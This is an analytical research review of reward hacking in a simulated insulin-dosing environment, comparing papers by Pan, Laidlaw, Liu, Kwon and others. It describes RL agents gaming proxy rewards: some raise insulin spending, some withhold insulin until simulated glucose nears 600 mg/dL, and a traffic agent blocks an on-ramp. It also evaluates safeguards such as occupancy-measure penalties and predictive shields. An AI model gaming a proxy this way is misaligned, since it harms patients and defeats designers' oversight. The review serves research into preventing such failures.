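The experiment runs in Fox and colleagues' simulator, and the agent has the same learning algorithm, inputs and five-minute steps as theirs. The proxy reward is the negative of glycaemic risk. The true reward is the negative of the patient's expected cost, which is the cost of hospital visits plus the cost of insulin. The agent never learns any prices. Pan and colleagues vary the size of its neural network as a measure of capability. (Across their four environments they also vary training time, the fineness of the available actions and the noise in the observations.)

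Larger networks reduced hypoglycaemic risk and gave more insulin. Fewer lows should mean fewer emergency visits, but the extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved at the prices Pan and colleagues use, \$1,350 per visit and 32 cents per unit of insulin. The true reward therefore fell as the proxy reward rose. The larger networks were better at the task they trained on, so failed training can't explain the higher cost.

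More insulin could come with fewer lows because lows depend more on when insulin is active than on the daily total. A controller that doses more at meals and cuts back sooner when glucose is falling can lower average glucose and still avoid lows. In the simulator's equations, a badly controlled patient can also need less insulin. The kidneys remove glucose without insulin once it rises above a threshold, so a patient whose glucose runs very high after meals needs fewer units than one who stays in range. This explanation is an inference from the equations, and Pan and colleagues did not test it.

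With the glucose reward, the true reward fell gradually as agents became more capable. Pan and colleagues tested nine misspecified rewards, and five of them lowered the true reward as capability increased. The glucose reward is the only one of the five without a phase transition, their term for an abrupt change in the agent's behaviour at some level of capability. A phase transition did occur in their traffic simulator, where the proxy was average speed and large enough networks learned to block an on-ramp so that the highway traffic could keep moving.

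The difference makes sense because blocking a ramp is a separate strategy, which an agent either finds or doesn't, while the cost of insulin rises steadily with the dose. Every unit costs 32 cents, so a slightly better controller that gives slightly more insulin makes treatment slightly more expensive. Pan and colleagues warn that phase transitions make AI systems hard to monitor, because they can't be predicted from tests on weaker agents. A gradual trend is easier to extrapolate from small networks to large ones, but it is also easier to overlook. Someone comparing two networks of similar size would see a slightly healthier patient and a slightly larger bill, and nothing in the glucose readings would look wrong.

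### What the paper leaves out

Pan and colleagues plot the network sizes and both rewards without giving the values. The direction of the result is clear, but they don't report how many extra units of insulin a larger network gave or how many visits it prevented.

The text also doesn't explain how a glucose curve becomes an expected number of hospital visits. A virtual patient never has a seizure or calls an ambulance, so a formula has to estimate the visits, and it determines how much insulin costs the same as an hour of low glucose. If the formula assumes one visit for every 100 hours below 54 mg/dL, each of those hours costs \$13.50, as much as 42 units of insulin. If it assumes one visit for every 1,000 hours, each hour costs as much as 4.2 units. This assumption could decide the result as easily as the price of insulin could. The exact rule has to come from the code. *Reward hacking*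 (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2025), a catalogue entry for the four environments, lists the public code repository as the home page.

It is also unclear which risk formula served as the proxy. Pan and colleagues cite the Kovatchev risk, but Fox and colleagues used the Magni risk as the reward in their simulator because it worked better than time in range or distance from a target. Liu and colleagues, who reused the benchmark in 2026, list its health reward as "magni_bg". The choice affects treatment cost, because an agent trained on the Kovatchev risk should aim for lower glucose, and so use more insulin, than one trained on the Magni risk.

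The paper's summary table gives the glucose objective as "minimize health risk", but the true reward is cost in the text. The same table marks the glucose case as misaligned, meaning that the true reward fell. Health risk improved, so the true reward must be cost, as the text describes it.

### When extra insulin pays for itself

Suppose a larger network gives $\Delta U$ more units of insulin a year than a smaller one and prevents $\Delta V$ emergency visits. If a unit costs $p$ dollars, the yearly cost changes by

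$$\Delta C = p\,\Delta U - 1350\,\Delta V$$

If insulin costs 32 cents a unit, one visit costs as much as 4,219 units, enough for a patient who uses 40 units a day for about three and a half months. Ten extra units a day cost \$1,168 a year, so they break even if they prevent 0.87 visits a year, or about one every 14 months.

A controller can save at most the cost of the emergency visits a patient would otherwise have made. If a patient on the smaller network needs emergency care once every two years, preventing every visit saves \$675 a year. A larger network that gives this patient ten extra units of insulin a day loses true reward even if it never causes another low, because the extra insulin costs more than \$675 a year.

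Counting visits directly would be a poor way to measure the difference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reuses the environment with runs of 5,760 steps, or 20 days. Ten extra units of insulin a day cost \$64 over that period, as much as 0.047 visits. The cost comparison would therefore depend on a difference of one visit in about 21 runs, which would take hundreds of runs to detect.

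US insulin prices have fallen since the paper appeared. In May 2023 Eli Lilly cut the list price of its unbranded rapid-acting insulin to \$25 for a 1,000-unit vial, or 2.5 cents a unit. In October 2025 California announced that 1,500-unit packs of long-acting insulin pens would sell for \$55 from January 2026, or 3.67 cents a unit. Pumps use rapid-acting insulin, so the California price is only a guide to the general level. The table shows how many visits ten extra units a day must prevent each year at these prices. The 10-cent row is an intermediate case, and the last column doubles the cost of a visit to show the effect of higher hospital prices.

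| Price per unit | Yearly cost of ten extra units a day | Visits to prevent at \$1,350 each | Visits to prevent at \$2,700 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 cents | \$1,168 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 10 cents | \$365 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 3.67 cents | \$134 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2.5 cents | \$91 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

If a larger network gave ten extra units of insulin a day, the published result implies that it prevented fewer than 0.87 visits a year. At 2.5 cents a unit and \$1,350 a visit, the result holds only if the network prevented fewer than 0.07 visits a year, or about one every 15 years. Between 0.07 and 0.87, the result reverses. For example, a network that prevents 0.4 visits a year adds \$628 to the yearly cost at the old insulin price but saves \$449 at 2.5 cents a unit.

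The result probably reverses for patients who regularly need emergency help for lows, but it holds for patients who almost never do. The agent would give the same doses in both cases because its training did not include prices. If a manufacturer changes a price after training, that can change whether the agent's behavior counts as hacking.

Some errors in the simulator lower the estimated number of prevented visits, and others raise it. The 2008 version produces too few episodes of low blood sugar under ordinary treatment, which would understate the value of a safer controller. That value would be overstated in Fox and colleagues' simulations because their virtual patients never eat to correct a low.

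A bigger problem is that the cost formula may assign no cost to high glucose. The \$1,350 is the price of an emergency visit for hypoglycaemia, and if the formula counts only such visits, the cheapest treatment is no insulin at all. At the old price, a patient on 40 units a day would save \$4,672 a year by stopping and would have no lows caused by insulin. A real patient who stopped would develop ketoacidosis and, without treatment, die. This flaw matters much more when an agent trains on cost, as in the experiments with the opposite pairing, than when cost is only used to score agents trained on health risk, because the health-risk reward penalises high glucose.

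### Whether a healthier patient can be a case of reward hacking

Arguably, the larger networks did what a doctor would want, since they reduced the patient's risk and look bad only because the score leaves out most of that benefit. Later users of the benchmark seem to share this view of the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues describe patient health as the true reward and the cost of insulin as the proxy, and Liu and colleagues use the same pairing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report using the same environments and configurations as Pan and colleagues, but their ground truth is "a standard measure of health risk". Anyone comparing results across these papers has to check which reward each paper treats as the true one.

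Formal definitions of misspecification take the true reward as given, so they don't determine which of two conflicting goals is the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call a reward misspecified if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the best achievable. By that test, health risk and cost are each misspecified as a stand-in for the other.

The correlation condition in Laidlaw and colleagues' stricter definition doesn't distinguish the proxy from the true reward either, because correlation is symmetric. If cost is an acceptable proxy for health risk under some controller, the reverse also holds under that controller. Pan and colleagues' result may not count as hacking under this definition, since they compare networks only with each other and not with an ordinary controller.

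Laidlaw and colleagues base the true reward on what the system's designer intends. That works when the designer's goal is clear, but a patient, a hospital and an insurer may each want something different from an insulin pump.

Pan and colleagues defend cost as the goal by pointing out that some patients can't afford their insulin. They cite a 2019 survey by Herkert and colleagues, which found that about a quarter of patients at a Connecticut diabetes clinic had used less insulin than prescribed because of its cost. The survey covers one clinic and predates the insulin price cuts, so it is weak evidence about how common rationing is today. It does show that cost can keep patients from taking a dose that is medically right for them.

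Suppose a patient can afford 1,200 units a month, which cost \$384 at the old price. They last 30 days if the controller gives 40 units a day, but only 24 days if it gives 50, and the patient then has to go without or find more money. The controller that gives 50 units could have the lower risk in a simulator that never runs out of insulin and still leave this patient in much greater danger. Ignoring cost is therefore a serious error for such a patient, even if health is the only goal.

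But this argument supports a spending limit rather than the use of cost as the true reward. Under a limit of 1,200 units, the best controller uses the insulin to keep the patient as healthy as possible. If the true reward is cost, a controller that prevents just as many emergency visits with 600 units scores better, even if glucose is high all month.

The true reward adds the insulin bill to the hospital bill, but in the United States different parties often pay the two bills. Since 2023, patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, have paid at most \$35 for a month's supply of each covered insulin. If such a patient uses ten more units a day, the insurer may pay the whole increase. An uninsured patient may have to pay both bills in full. Minimising the total therefore fits the interests of a public health system or an insurer better than those of most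 patients.

A more realistic goal would include both health and money. The larger network would then be better if the reduction in risk were worth more than the extra cost. If the network that adds \$628 a year at the old price lowered the average Magni risk from 8.86 to 6.50, the difference between PID control and the trained agent in Fox and colleagues' results, anyone willing to pay more than about \$266 a year for each point of risk should prefer it. Pan and colleagues' true reward counts health only through the hospital visits it prevents, and the reversed pairing ignores money. Liu and colleagues touch on the difficulty of combining goals. They kept single-feature rewards in the glucose environment because the simulator's several measures of health are hard to combine without knowing the clinical intent.

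Designers can find the weights by asking the people affected. Emerson and colleagues' PAINT lets patients mark the parts of their own records that they like, and a patient on a tight budget could give low marks to days that used a lot of insulin. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start from a designer's reward, ask a person which of two complete runs they prefer, and learn a correction that makes the reward match the answers. In their glucose experiment, however, the health-risk formula generates the answers, so the answers don't account for treatment cost.

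The method is also designed for proxies that need correcting in only a few situations. Every dose of insulin adds to the cost, so a correction for cost would have to apply in almost every situation. And a person comparing two glucose curves can't express a preference about cost unless the display also shows each treatment's price.

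## Training on insulin cost when the true reward is health risk

Laidlaw and colleagues use the same glucose environment but swap the two goals. They train the agent on a reward that prioritizes insulin cost and score it on health risk. Without any safeguard, the agent has about eight times the health risk of an ordinary controller. This is easier to interpret than Pan and colleagues' result because the harm is to the patient's health rather than a higher hospital or insulin bill.

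### The two rewards

The true reward is a standard measure of the patient's health risk, and the proxy "prioritizes the monetary cost of insulin". The environment's description gives no formula for either. Liu and colleagues, who follow the same setup, use the Magni risk as the health measure and "expected patient cost" as the proxy.

The true reward that Pan and colleagues describe adds the cost of hospital visits to the cost of insulin. If the proxy is the same function, it penalizes severe glucose lows through the hospital bill, but if it counts only insulin, it doesn't penalize lows at all. The agent can save money by giving less insulin in both cases, so the choice of formula probably doesn't change the direction of the error. It does affect how well the proxy works near normal glucose, where a penalty for lows would discourage overdosing.

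### The reference policy and the agent

The reference policy is a neural network trained by behavioural cloning. It learns to reproduce a PID controller's doses from records of the controller treating the virtual patient. In their traffic experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues explain this choice by saying that reference policies in practice are often learned by imitation. The network also assigns a probability to every possible dose, which makes it easier to measure how far another policy has moved from it.

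The agent uses a recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next, with three LSTM layers of 64 units. The researchers chose it because the agent observes a history of glucose readings and insulin doses. Training takes 500 rounds of 100,000 steps, or about 475 simulated years at five minutes per step. Fox and colleagues used 16.5 simulated years for each policy they trained from scratch.

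The agent starts as a copy of the reference policy, so its dosing is ordinary at first and any harm comes from what it learns afterwards. The researchers tuned the training settings so that the agent would optimise the proxy well and hack it when nothing prevented this. Their result shows that hacking can happen in this environment, but it is weak evidence of how often an agent trained without such tuning would do it.

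### When insulin cost counts as a proxy

Insulin cost counts as a proxy only if it meets the correlation condition in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of hacking. With $\tilde R$ for the proxy and $R$ for the true reward, that condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r > 0$$

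The expectation is over the states and doses that the reference policy visits, written $\mu_{\text{ref}}$. $J$ is the average reward per step under that policy, with early steps weighted more. The two $\sigma$ terms are standard deviations, and the result $r$ is an ordinary correlation coefficient.

Suppose a reference controller spends equal time in four situations. The doses in this example are invented, and the risks use the multiplier 3.35506.

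| Glucose (mg/dL) | Dose in one step (units) | Magni risk |
|---|---|---|
| 112.5 | 0.05 | 2.1 |
| 139 | 0.07 | 0.0 |
| 180 | 0.12 | 3.1 |
| 250 | 0.20 | 15.7 |

The correlation between low spending and low risk is 0.93, so insulin cost looks like an excellent proxy. If an agent stopped giving insulin and glucose settled at 400 mg/dL, the risk would be 50.3. Adding this as a fifth situation, as common as each of the others, would change the correlation to −0.41. Insulin cost would still qualify as a proxy, because the reference controller never visits the fifth situation.

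Whether insulin cost qualifies as a proxy for health depends on the reference policy. The Magni risk at 50 mg/dL is also 50.3, and a sensible controller gives no insulin at that level. If the reference policy spent a fifth of its time there, the correlation would be −0.41, and insulin cost would not qualify. An experimenter who has both rewards can calculate $r$ from the reference policy's runs before training, and should report it.

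Laidlaw and colleagues find a positive correlation under their reference policy, so the cost reward qualifies.

### How much harm the proxy caused

The table gives the true reward in thousands, as the median of five training runs. Values closer to zero are better. The last column is an estimate. It assumes that each run lasts 5,760 steps, the length Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report for this environment, and that ending a run early carries no extra penalty.

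| Policy | True reward (thousands) | Average risk per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | 12.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −599.0 | 104.0 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | 7.5 |
| Proxy, with the best penalty on unusual doses | −73.4 | 12.7 |
| Proxy, with the best penalty on unusual states and doses | −47.6 | 8.3 |

The agent trained on the proxy alone scores far below the reference policy, so it meets the definition of hacking. Its average Magni risk of 104 is what a patient would have if glucose stayed at about 600 mg/dL. The five runs had similar scores, with a standard deviation of only 1.6 thousand, as expected if every agent had cut insulin about as far as it could.

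In the control, the same kind of agent trained on the true reward in the same simulator and reached −43.4, well above the reference policy. This result rules out most other explanations for the damage, including the simulator and the learning algorithm.

The reference policy may not be very good, since its estimated risk of 12.6 is worse than the median of 8.86 for the PID controllers that Fox and colleagues tuned for each patient. At 8.86 per step, a run would score about −51. The agent with the best penalty on states and doses would still narrowly beat that. The comparison is rough because the patients and meals may differ.

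### How small changes in dose add up

A plot in Laidlaw and colleagues' paper illustrates the mechanism by showing the doses and glucose levels of two policies. Because of the cost penalty, one policy is slightly more likely than the reference policy to give a little less insulin. Its doses look much like the reference policy's, but its typical glucose level is far outside the healthy range.

This is possible because each dose is small. A patient who needs 20 units of basal insulin a day gets about 0.07 units every five minutes, so an agent can stop the basal supply by reducing each dose by 0.07 units. That is just over 1% of the 5.4-unit breakfast bolus from the earlier example.

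Even a partial cut in insulin raises glucose substantially. Suppose the agent gives 0.02 units less at every step to the virtual adult whose glucose falls by 35.7 mg/dL per unit. Each reduction raises glucose by only 0.7 mg/dL. Over a day, the 288 reductions add up to 5.8 units, enough to raise glucose by about 206 mg/dL if nothing else changed. The body limits the rise, partly because the kidneys remove glucose once it is high, but the patient's glucose still ends up much higher than before.

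An obvious safeguard is to penalise the agent for choosing doses that the reference policy would be unlikely to choose in the same situation. The usual measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If both policies spread their doses in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 units, lowering the average dose by 0.02 units gives a divergence of

$$\frac{0.02^2}{2\times 0.2^2} = 0.005$$

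The divergence is just as tiny when glucose is 500 mg/dL as when it is 120. The penalty measures how unusual the dose is in a given state, regardless of how unusual that state is.

A real PID controller would counteract the drift, since it gives more insulin as glucose rises. The imitation may do so less, because it learned from records of a working controller, which probably contain few readings of 400 or 500 mg/dL. Its doses at those levels are therefore extrapolations, and staying close to them offers little protection.

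A strong enough penalty on doses prevents most of the damage, raising the score from −599.0 to about −73, but no penalty strength tested beat the reference policy's −72.6. The agent could still withhold insulin under weak penalties, and strong ones mostly kept it close to its starting policy.

### Penalising unusual glucose levels

Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise the agent for reaching situations that the reference policy rarely reaches. Laidlaw (2023), in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, had tried an earlier form of this method in a gridworld and a driving simulator. The later paper applies it to glucose, with the training objective

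$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $\mu_\pi$ describes how often the agent visits each combination of state and dose, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

Suppose we ignore doses and track only whether glucose is above or below 300 mg/dL, and the reference policy spends 1% of its time above 300. The square root in the penalty is 0.10 if the agent spends 2% of its time there, and 4.9 if it spends half its time there. The agent can't avoid the penalty by making each change in dose small, because the penalty depends on the resulting glucose levels.

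The two sets of frequencies are too complicated to compare directly, so a second network learns to tell the agent's records from the reference policy's, and its output is used to estimate the ratio. The researchers call the method occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO).

With the best penalty strength, ORPO reached −47.6, closing 86% of the gap between the reference policy and the agent trained on the true reward, even though the ORPO agent never trained on health risk. Near the reference policy's behaviour, lower cost evidently coincides with lower risk often enough for the proxy to be useful.

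The result depends heavily on the strength of the penalty. This table gives the true reward in thousands for the $\chi^2$ penalty applied to doses alone and to states and doses together. (The paper's main results round the best value to −47.6, as above.)

| Strength $\lambda$ | Penalty on doses | Penalty on states and doses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −580.7 | −164.0 |
| 0.001 | −94.2 | −127.0 |
| 0.0025 | −97.1 | −93.3 |
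| 0.005 | −76.6 | −55.2 |
| 0.01 | −84.7 | −47.5 |
| 0.025 | −85.6 | −50.9 |
| 0.05 | −74.8 | −113.3 |

When the penalty covers states and doses, only three of the seven penalty strengths tested beat the reference policy. The researchers picked the best one using the true reward, which a designer outside a simulator usually doesn't have.

The drop to −113.3 at the highest strength is odd, because a stronger penalty should keep the agent closer to the reference policy. The paper proves that a strength of $\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is enough to prevent hacking if the agent optimises the objective exactly. For glucose, the researchers set $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ to 0.05, so a strength of 0.05 should be enough for any positive correlation. The agent still scored well below the policy it started from.

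One possible reason is that the second network's estimate is poor, so a large $\lambda$ mostly amplifies its errors. Another is that the guarantee applies to discounted rewards, which give little weight to rewards after the first day, while the score seems to cover the whole run. Although the theorem is sound, the glucose results show that an agent trained in practice can lack the protection it guarantees.

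### The 2026 robust-optimization results

Liu and colleagues try to make the method less dependent on one particular proxy. Their agent trains for the worst case among all reward functions that have a correlation of $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy. If the proxy is rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under that policy, the worst-case score is

$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde R] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde R]^2}$$

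They call the method Max-Min. They compare it with ORPO and with a version of ORPO that trains the second network for longer.

| Policy | True reward (thousands) | Rescaled true reward (thousands) | Patient cost score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −79.7 | 0 | −117.75 | 0 |
| ORPO | −49.7 | 6.0 | −67.51 | −27.54 |
| ORPO, longer training of the second network | −48.3 | 6.3 | −59.57 | −8.79 |
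| Max-Min | −48.2 | 6.3 | −66.42 | −1.71 |

The two columns for true reward are easy to confuse. The paper's main results use the rescaled version, which is one-fifth of the improvement over the reference policy, so the 6.3 reported there is not comparable with the −47.6 in Laidlaw and colleagues' table.

Even the unscaled scores differ between the papers. Liu and colleagues use the reference policies that come with the ORPO code, but their glucose reference scores −79.7, compared with −72.6 in the original paper. Differences in the test runs or the software could explain this. Improvements over each paper's own reference are safer to compare. These are 34% for ORPO in the original paper, 38% for ORPO in the newer one, and 40% for Max-Min.

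Max-Min therefore helps the patient little more than ORPO does, and no more than ORPO with longer training of the second network. Its worst-case score is better, but at −1.71 it is still below the reference policy's score of zero, so the method doesn't guarantee an improvement for every reward function it considers. The agent starts as a copy of the reference policy, so it could have kept a worst-case score of zero by not changing. Either training lowered the score it was meant to raise, or the estimate of that score is inaccurate. The researchers suspect that the second network misses rare events in this environment.

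The choice of $r$ matters as much as the choice of $\lambda$ does in ORPO. Of the nine values tried, from 0.1 to 0.9, the six lowest all left the patient worse off than the reference policy did, even though a low $r$ is supposed to make the agent more cautious. The score at 0.1 was −169.3.

The best true reward was −33.3, at $r = 0.8$. This beats the −43.4 that Laidlaw and colleagues got by training on health risk itself, so −43.4 is probably not the best achievable, although the two scales may not match exactly.

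Liu and colleagues report $r = 0.9$ as their main glucose result because it had the best worst-case score. Selecting $r$ this way is more realistic than using the true reward. But a higher $r$ also shrinks the set of reward functions that the agent has to guard against, so scores for different values of $r$ don't measure the same thing. The method is also slower than the original ORPO, taking about 37 hours instead of 7 to train the glucose agent on one graphics card.

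The proxy may include more than the cost of insulin. Under ORPO, patient cost fell by 43% while health risk fell by 38%. If that cost is dollars spent on insulin over 20 days, at the old price of 32 cents a unit, the patient went from about 18 units a day to 11 and became healthier. That is hard to believe unless the reference policy was overdosing badly. The result makes more sense if the cost includes hospital visits for low blood sugar and the new policy prevents some of them, which would fit the name "expected patient cost".

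### The two pairings compared

| | Pan and colleagues | Laidlaw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Low health risk | Low insulin cost |
| True reward | Low treatment cost | Low health risk |
| Dosing error, judged by the true reward | More insulin than the avoided hospital visits pay for | Too little insulin |
| Who is harmed | Whoever pays for the treatment | The patient |
| Comparison | Larger networks with smaller ones | The trained agent with a reference policy |
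| Result | Cost rises gradually with network size | Risk is about eight times the reference policy's |

Because the pairings are opposites, a phrase such as "our method improved the true reward in the glucose environment" is ambiguous by itself. It means that treatment became cheaper, and the patient's glucose may have got worse, if the paper uses the rewards of Pan and colleagues, but that the patient became healthier if it uses those of Laidlaw and colleagues. An agent that gives almost no insulin could be among the best under Pan and colleagues' true reward and among the worst under Laidlaw and colleagues'.

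The simulator's name isn't enough to identify the problem being studied either. Training an agent on the default *simglucose* reward, the change in risk, is a third problem, with no separate proxy.

The choice of pairing also affects which safeguards are worth testing. Limits on overdosing could reduce spending under the first pairing but do nothing under the second, so a method that prevents reward hacking in one version of the environment needs a separate test in the other.

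A paper has to give both reward formulas and identify the true reward for its glucose results to be comparable with those of other papers. It also has to report the run length, any penalty for ending a run early, and the reference policy's score under both rewards. The reference scores are especially useful because a difference such as −72.6 against −79.7 shows that two papers are using slightly different tests.

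## Testing on patients the agent was not trained on

A dose that corrects high glucose in one virtual patient can endanger another, so the harm from a misspecified reward depends partly on which patient the agent treats.

### How virtual patients differ

The 30 patients in simglucose need between 16 and 68 units of insulin a day. Fox and colleagues give the range as 16 to 60 in their text, but their table goes up to 68.3. Kwon and colleagues, who adapt the same 30 patients, report body weights from 23.7 kg for the lightest child to 111.1 kg for the heaviest adult. The age groups overlap in insulin need, with child#005 needing 41 units a day and adult#004 needing 34.

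Fox and colleagues calculate each patient's carbohydrate ratio and correction factor from total daily insulin (TDI):

$$CR = \frac{500}{TDI}, \qquad CF = \frac{1800}{TDI}$$

The table compares the two patients at the ends of the range to show how much this matters. Its last two rows apply the formulas to a glucose reading of 180 mg/dL and to the 54-gram breakfast from earlier sections.

| | child#003 | adult#005 |
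|---|---|---|
| Age | 8 | 52 |
| Daily insulin (units) | 16.0 | 68.3 |
| Carbohydrate covered by one unit (grams) | 31.2 | 7.3 |
| Fall in glucose from one unit (mg/dL) | 112 | 26 |
| Glucose after one unit, starting at 180 (mg/dL) | 68 | 154 |
| Bolus for 54 grams of carbohydrate (units) | 1.7 | 7.4 |

A one-unit insulin dose that brings the adult back into range makes the child hypoglycaemic. If the child received the adult's breakfast bolus, the 5.6 extra units would be enough to lower glucose by more than 600 mg/dL, several times as far as the child's glucose can fall. If the adult received the child's bolus, the adult's glucose would end up about 150 mg/dL too high.

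These figures are rules of thumb, not simulation results. Dividing one formula by the other implies that a gram of carbohydrate raises glucose by 3.6 mg/dL in every patient. But in the simulator's equations, a gram has about 2.4 times as much effect in a child of average weight (36 kg) as in an adult of average weight (86 kg), because the glucose spreads through a smaller volume. simglucose comes with its own ratios, but Fox and colleagues replaced these with theirs because they got better control that way. The "basal-bolus" doses for adult#005 can therefore differ between papers.

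### One agent per patient or one for all

Most of the experiments in earlier sections train a separate agent for each patient and test it on the same patient with new meals and sensor noise. These tests show whether an agent can learn to treat one patient, but not whether it can then treat a different one.

Hettiarachchi, Malagutti and colleagues (2024), in *G2P2C*, trained separate agents for 20 simglucose patients and gave each patient 1,500 one-day tests. Their best agent, which receives no meal information, kept adults in range 72.7% of the time, against 71.0% for a basal-bolus rule with exact carbohydrate counts. In adolescents the agent did worse than the rule, with 64.3% against 71.4%, so which one looks better depends on the age group tested.

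Results for single patients vary even more. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with extra feedback from simulated human trainers. With the same method, time in range was 54% for child#003, 76% for adolescent#003 and 89% for adult#003. The feedback itself added between 18 and 30 percentage points over ordinary training, less than the 34 points between the child and the adult. (These averages cover the whole of training, including the early mistakes.)

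The alternative is to train one agent for all patients, using a randomly chosen patient in each episode. Unless the agent receives the patient's details, it has to infer their insulin sensitivity from how their glucose responded to recent doses. It also learns to maximize average reward across patients, so it may treat an unusual patient badly if that helps the rest.

An intermediate option is to train an agent on one patient and fine-tune it on another. Fox and colleagues tried this after making sure the agent's dose range suited each patient.

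### Scaling doses and transferring policies

Fox and colleagues set each patient's largest dose at 43.2 times that patient's basal rate, roughly the size of a meal bolus. A shared range of 0 to 7.4 units would suit adult#005, but child#003's basal dose, about 0.03 units every five minutes, would be less than half a percent of the maximum. An agent trying a dose from the middle of that range would give the child 3.7 units, enough to lower glucose by more than 400 mg/dL.

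The test of scaling used the four patients most prone to catastrophic failure: child#006, child#008, adolescent#002 and adult#009. Without scaling, the median risk rose by 13%, from 9.92 to 11.23. No failure rate is reported for this comparison, so it is unclear whether scaling also prevents simulated deaths. Scaling also gives the agent some knowledge of every patient from the start, because someone has to supply the patient's basal rate.

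In the transfer experiment, three agents, each fully trained on a single patient (one child, one adolescent and one adult), were fine-tuned on the other patients in the same age group. The PID controllers, which were tuned for each patient, had a median risk of 8.86.

| Training on the new patient | Median risk | Runs with lower risk than PID's median | Catastrophic failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.31 | Over 40% | 0% |
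| 5 rounds | Not reported | Not reported | 0.5% |
| 10 rounds (about half a year) | 7.95 | 59.6% | Not reported |
| 50 rounds (over two years) | 6.83 | Not reported | 0.22% |

On an unfamiliar patient, the transferred policy had about 50% more risk before fine-tuning than after full fine-tuning. However, it caused no catastrophic failures until fine-tuning began. Fox and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may make treatment too aggressive, and note that their method of selecting the final policy doesn't minimise failures. Since adapting an agent to a patient can lower average risk while increasing catastrophic failures, researchers need to report both.

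Training from scratch failed on adolescent#002 because this patient's glucose stays below the 1,000 mg/dL limit even after ten days without insulin. Fox and colleagues say no other virtual patient does this.

This isn't visible in the table of patients, where adolescent#002 needs 62 units a day, almost the same as adolescent#008. All three reinforcement-learning examples in Xie's documentation use adolescent#002, so anyone who copies them is experimenting on the most misleading patient of the 30.

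### The 2026 distribution-shift study

The January 2026 study by Kwon and colleagues asks whether an agent that is safe for one patient stays safe for others. It tests safe reinforcement learning, in which the agent has a cost to keep under a limit as well as a reward to maximise:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

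Here $C$ is a cost that rises when glucose is too low or too high, and $d$ is the limit. The eight algorithms enforce the limit in different ways. For example, PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag increase the weight on the cost while the agent exceeds the limit, and CRPO alternates between raising the reward and cutting the cost. All eight enforce the limit only on the patient used in training.

Each agent trained on one patient (child#01, adolescent#01 or adult#01) for five million steps, or about 48 simulated years, in one-day episodes. Kwon and colleagues then ran it for seven days at a time on patients #02 to #10 of the same age group, without further training. They did this for type 1 diabetes and two forms of type 2, with three random seeds. The table combines the results for all three diabetes types and uses the Kovatchev risk.

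| Algorithm | In range, training patient (%) | In range, new patients (%) | Risk, training patient | Risk, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | 3.27 | 5.88 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3 | 75.2 | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | 4.12 | 6.14 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | 4.70 | 6.40 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8 | 74.4 | 4.80 | 6.60 |
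| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | 20.34 | 19.97 |

PCPO had already failed in training. The other seven algorithms met the study's safety targets on the training patient (more than 80% of the time in range and a risk below 5) but missed both on new patients, where their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. The seven differed from each other by less than 4 points on new patients, so the change of patient had a larger effect than the choice of algorithm.

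The agent chooses a fraction of each patient's own maximum bolus, so wrongly scaled doses don't explain the loss. The longer runs don't explain it either, because the scores for the training patient also come from seven-day runs.

Part of the gap may come from the choice of training patient, though. Patients #02 to #10 might be harder to control even for an agent trained on them. In the *G2P2C* experiment, the easiest patient was "Adolescent0", which is probably adolescent#001 in a list that counts from zero. The simulators differ, so this is only a hint. Kwon and colleagues could settle the question by training agents on the other patients too. Fox and colleagues made that comparison in their transfer experiment and also found a substantial loss, so differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

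### The predictive shield

Kwon and colleagues propose a shield, a program that checks the agent's recommendations before the patient follows them. It forecasts glucose for each combination of the agent's most probable boluses and every possible meal size. If a forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high, the shield makes that combination much less likely to be recommended. When current glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the shield recommends carbohydrate and discourages any bolus. Between 60 and 80, it switches the forecasts off, because small forecast errors in that range had led to repeated snacks.

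The forecasting model adapts to a new patient without retraining. It contains several learned patterns of glucose change and uses the patient's recent records to find the best weights for combining them.

For type 1 diabetes, the shield raised PPO-Lag's time in range from 77.5% to 85.6% and CPO's from 80.8% to 85.5%. The gains of 13–14% in the abstract are for type 2 diabetes. The reported average gain for type 1 is 6.1 points, but this seems to leave out CUP and PCPO, which got slightly worse with the shield. The average across all eight algorithms is 4.5 points.

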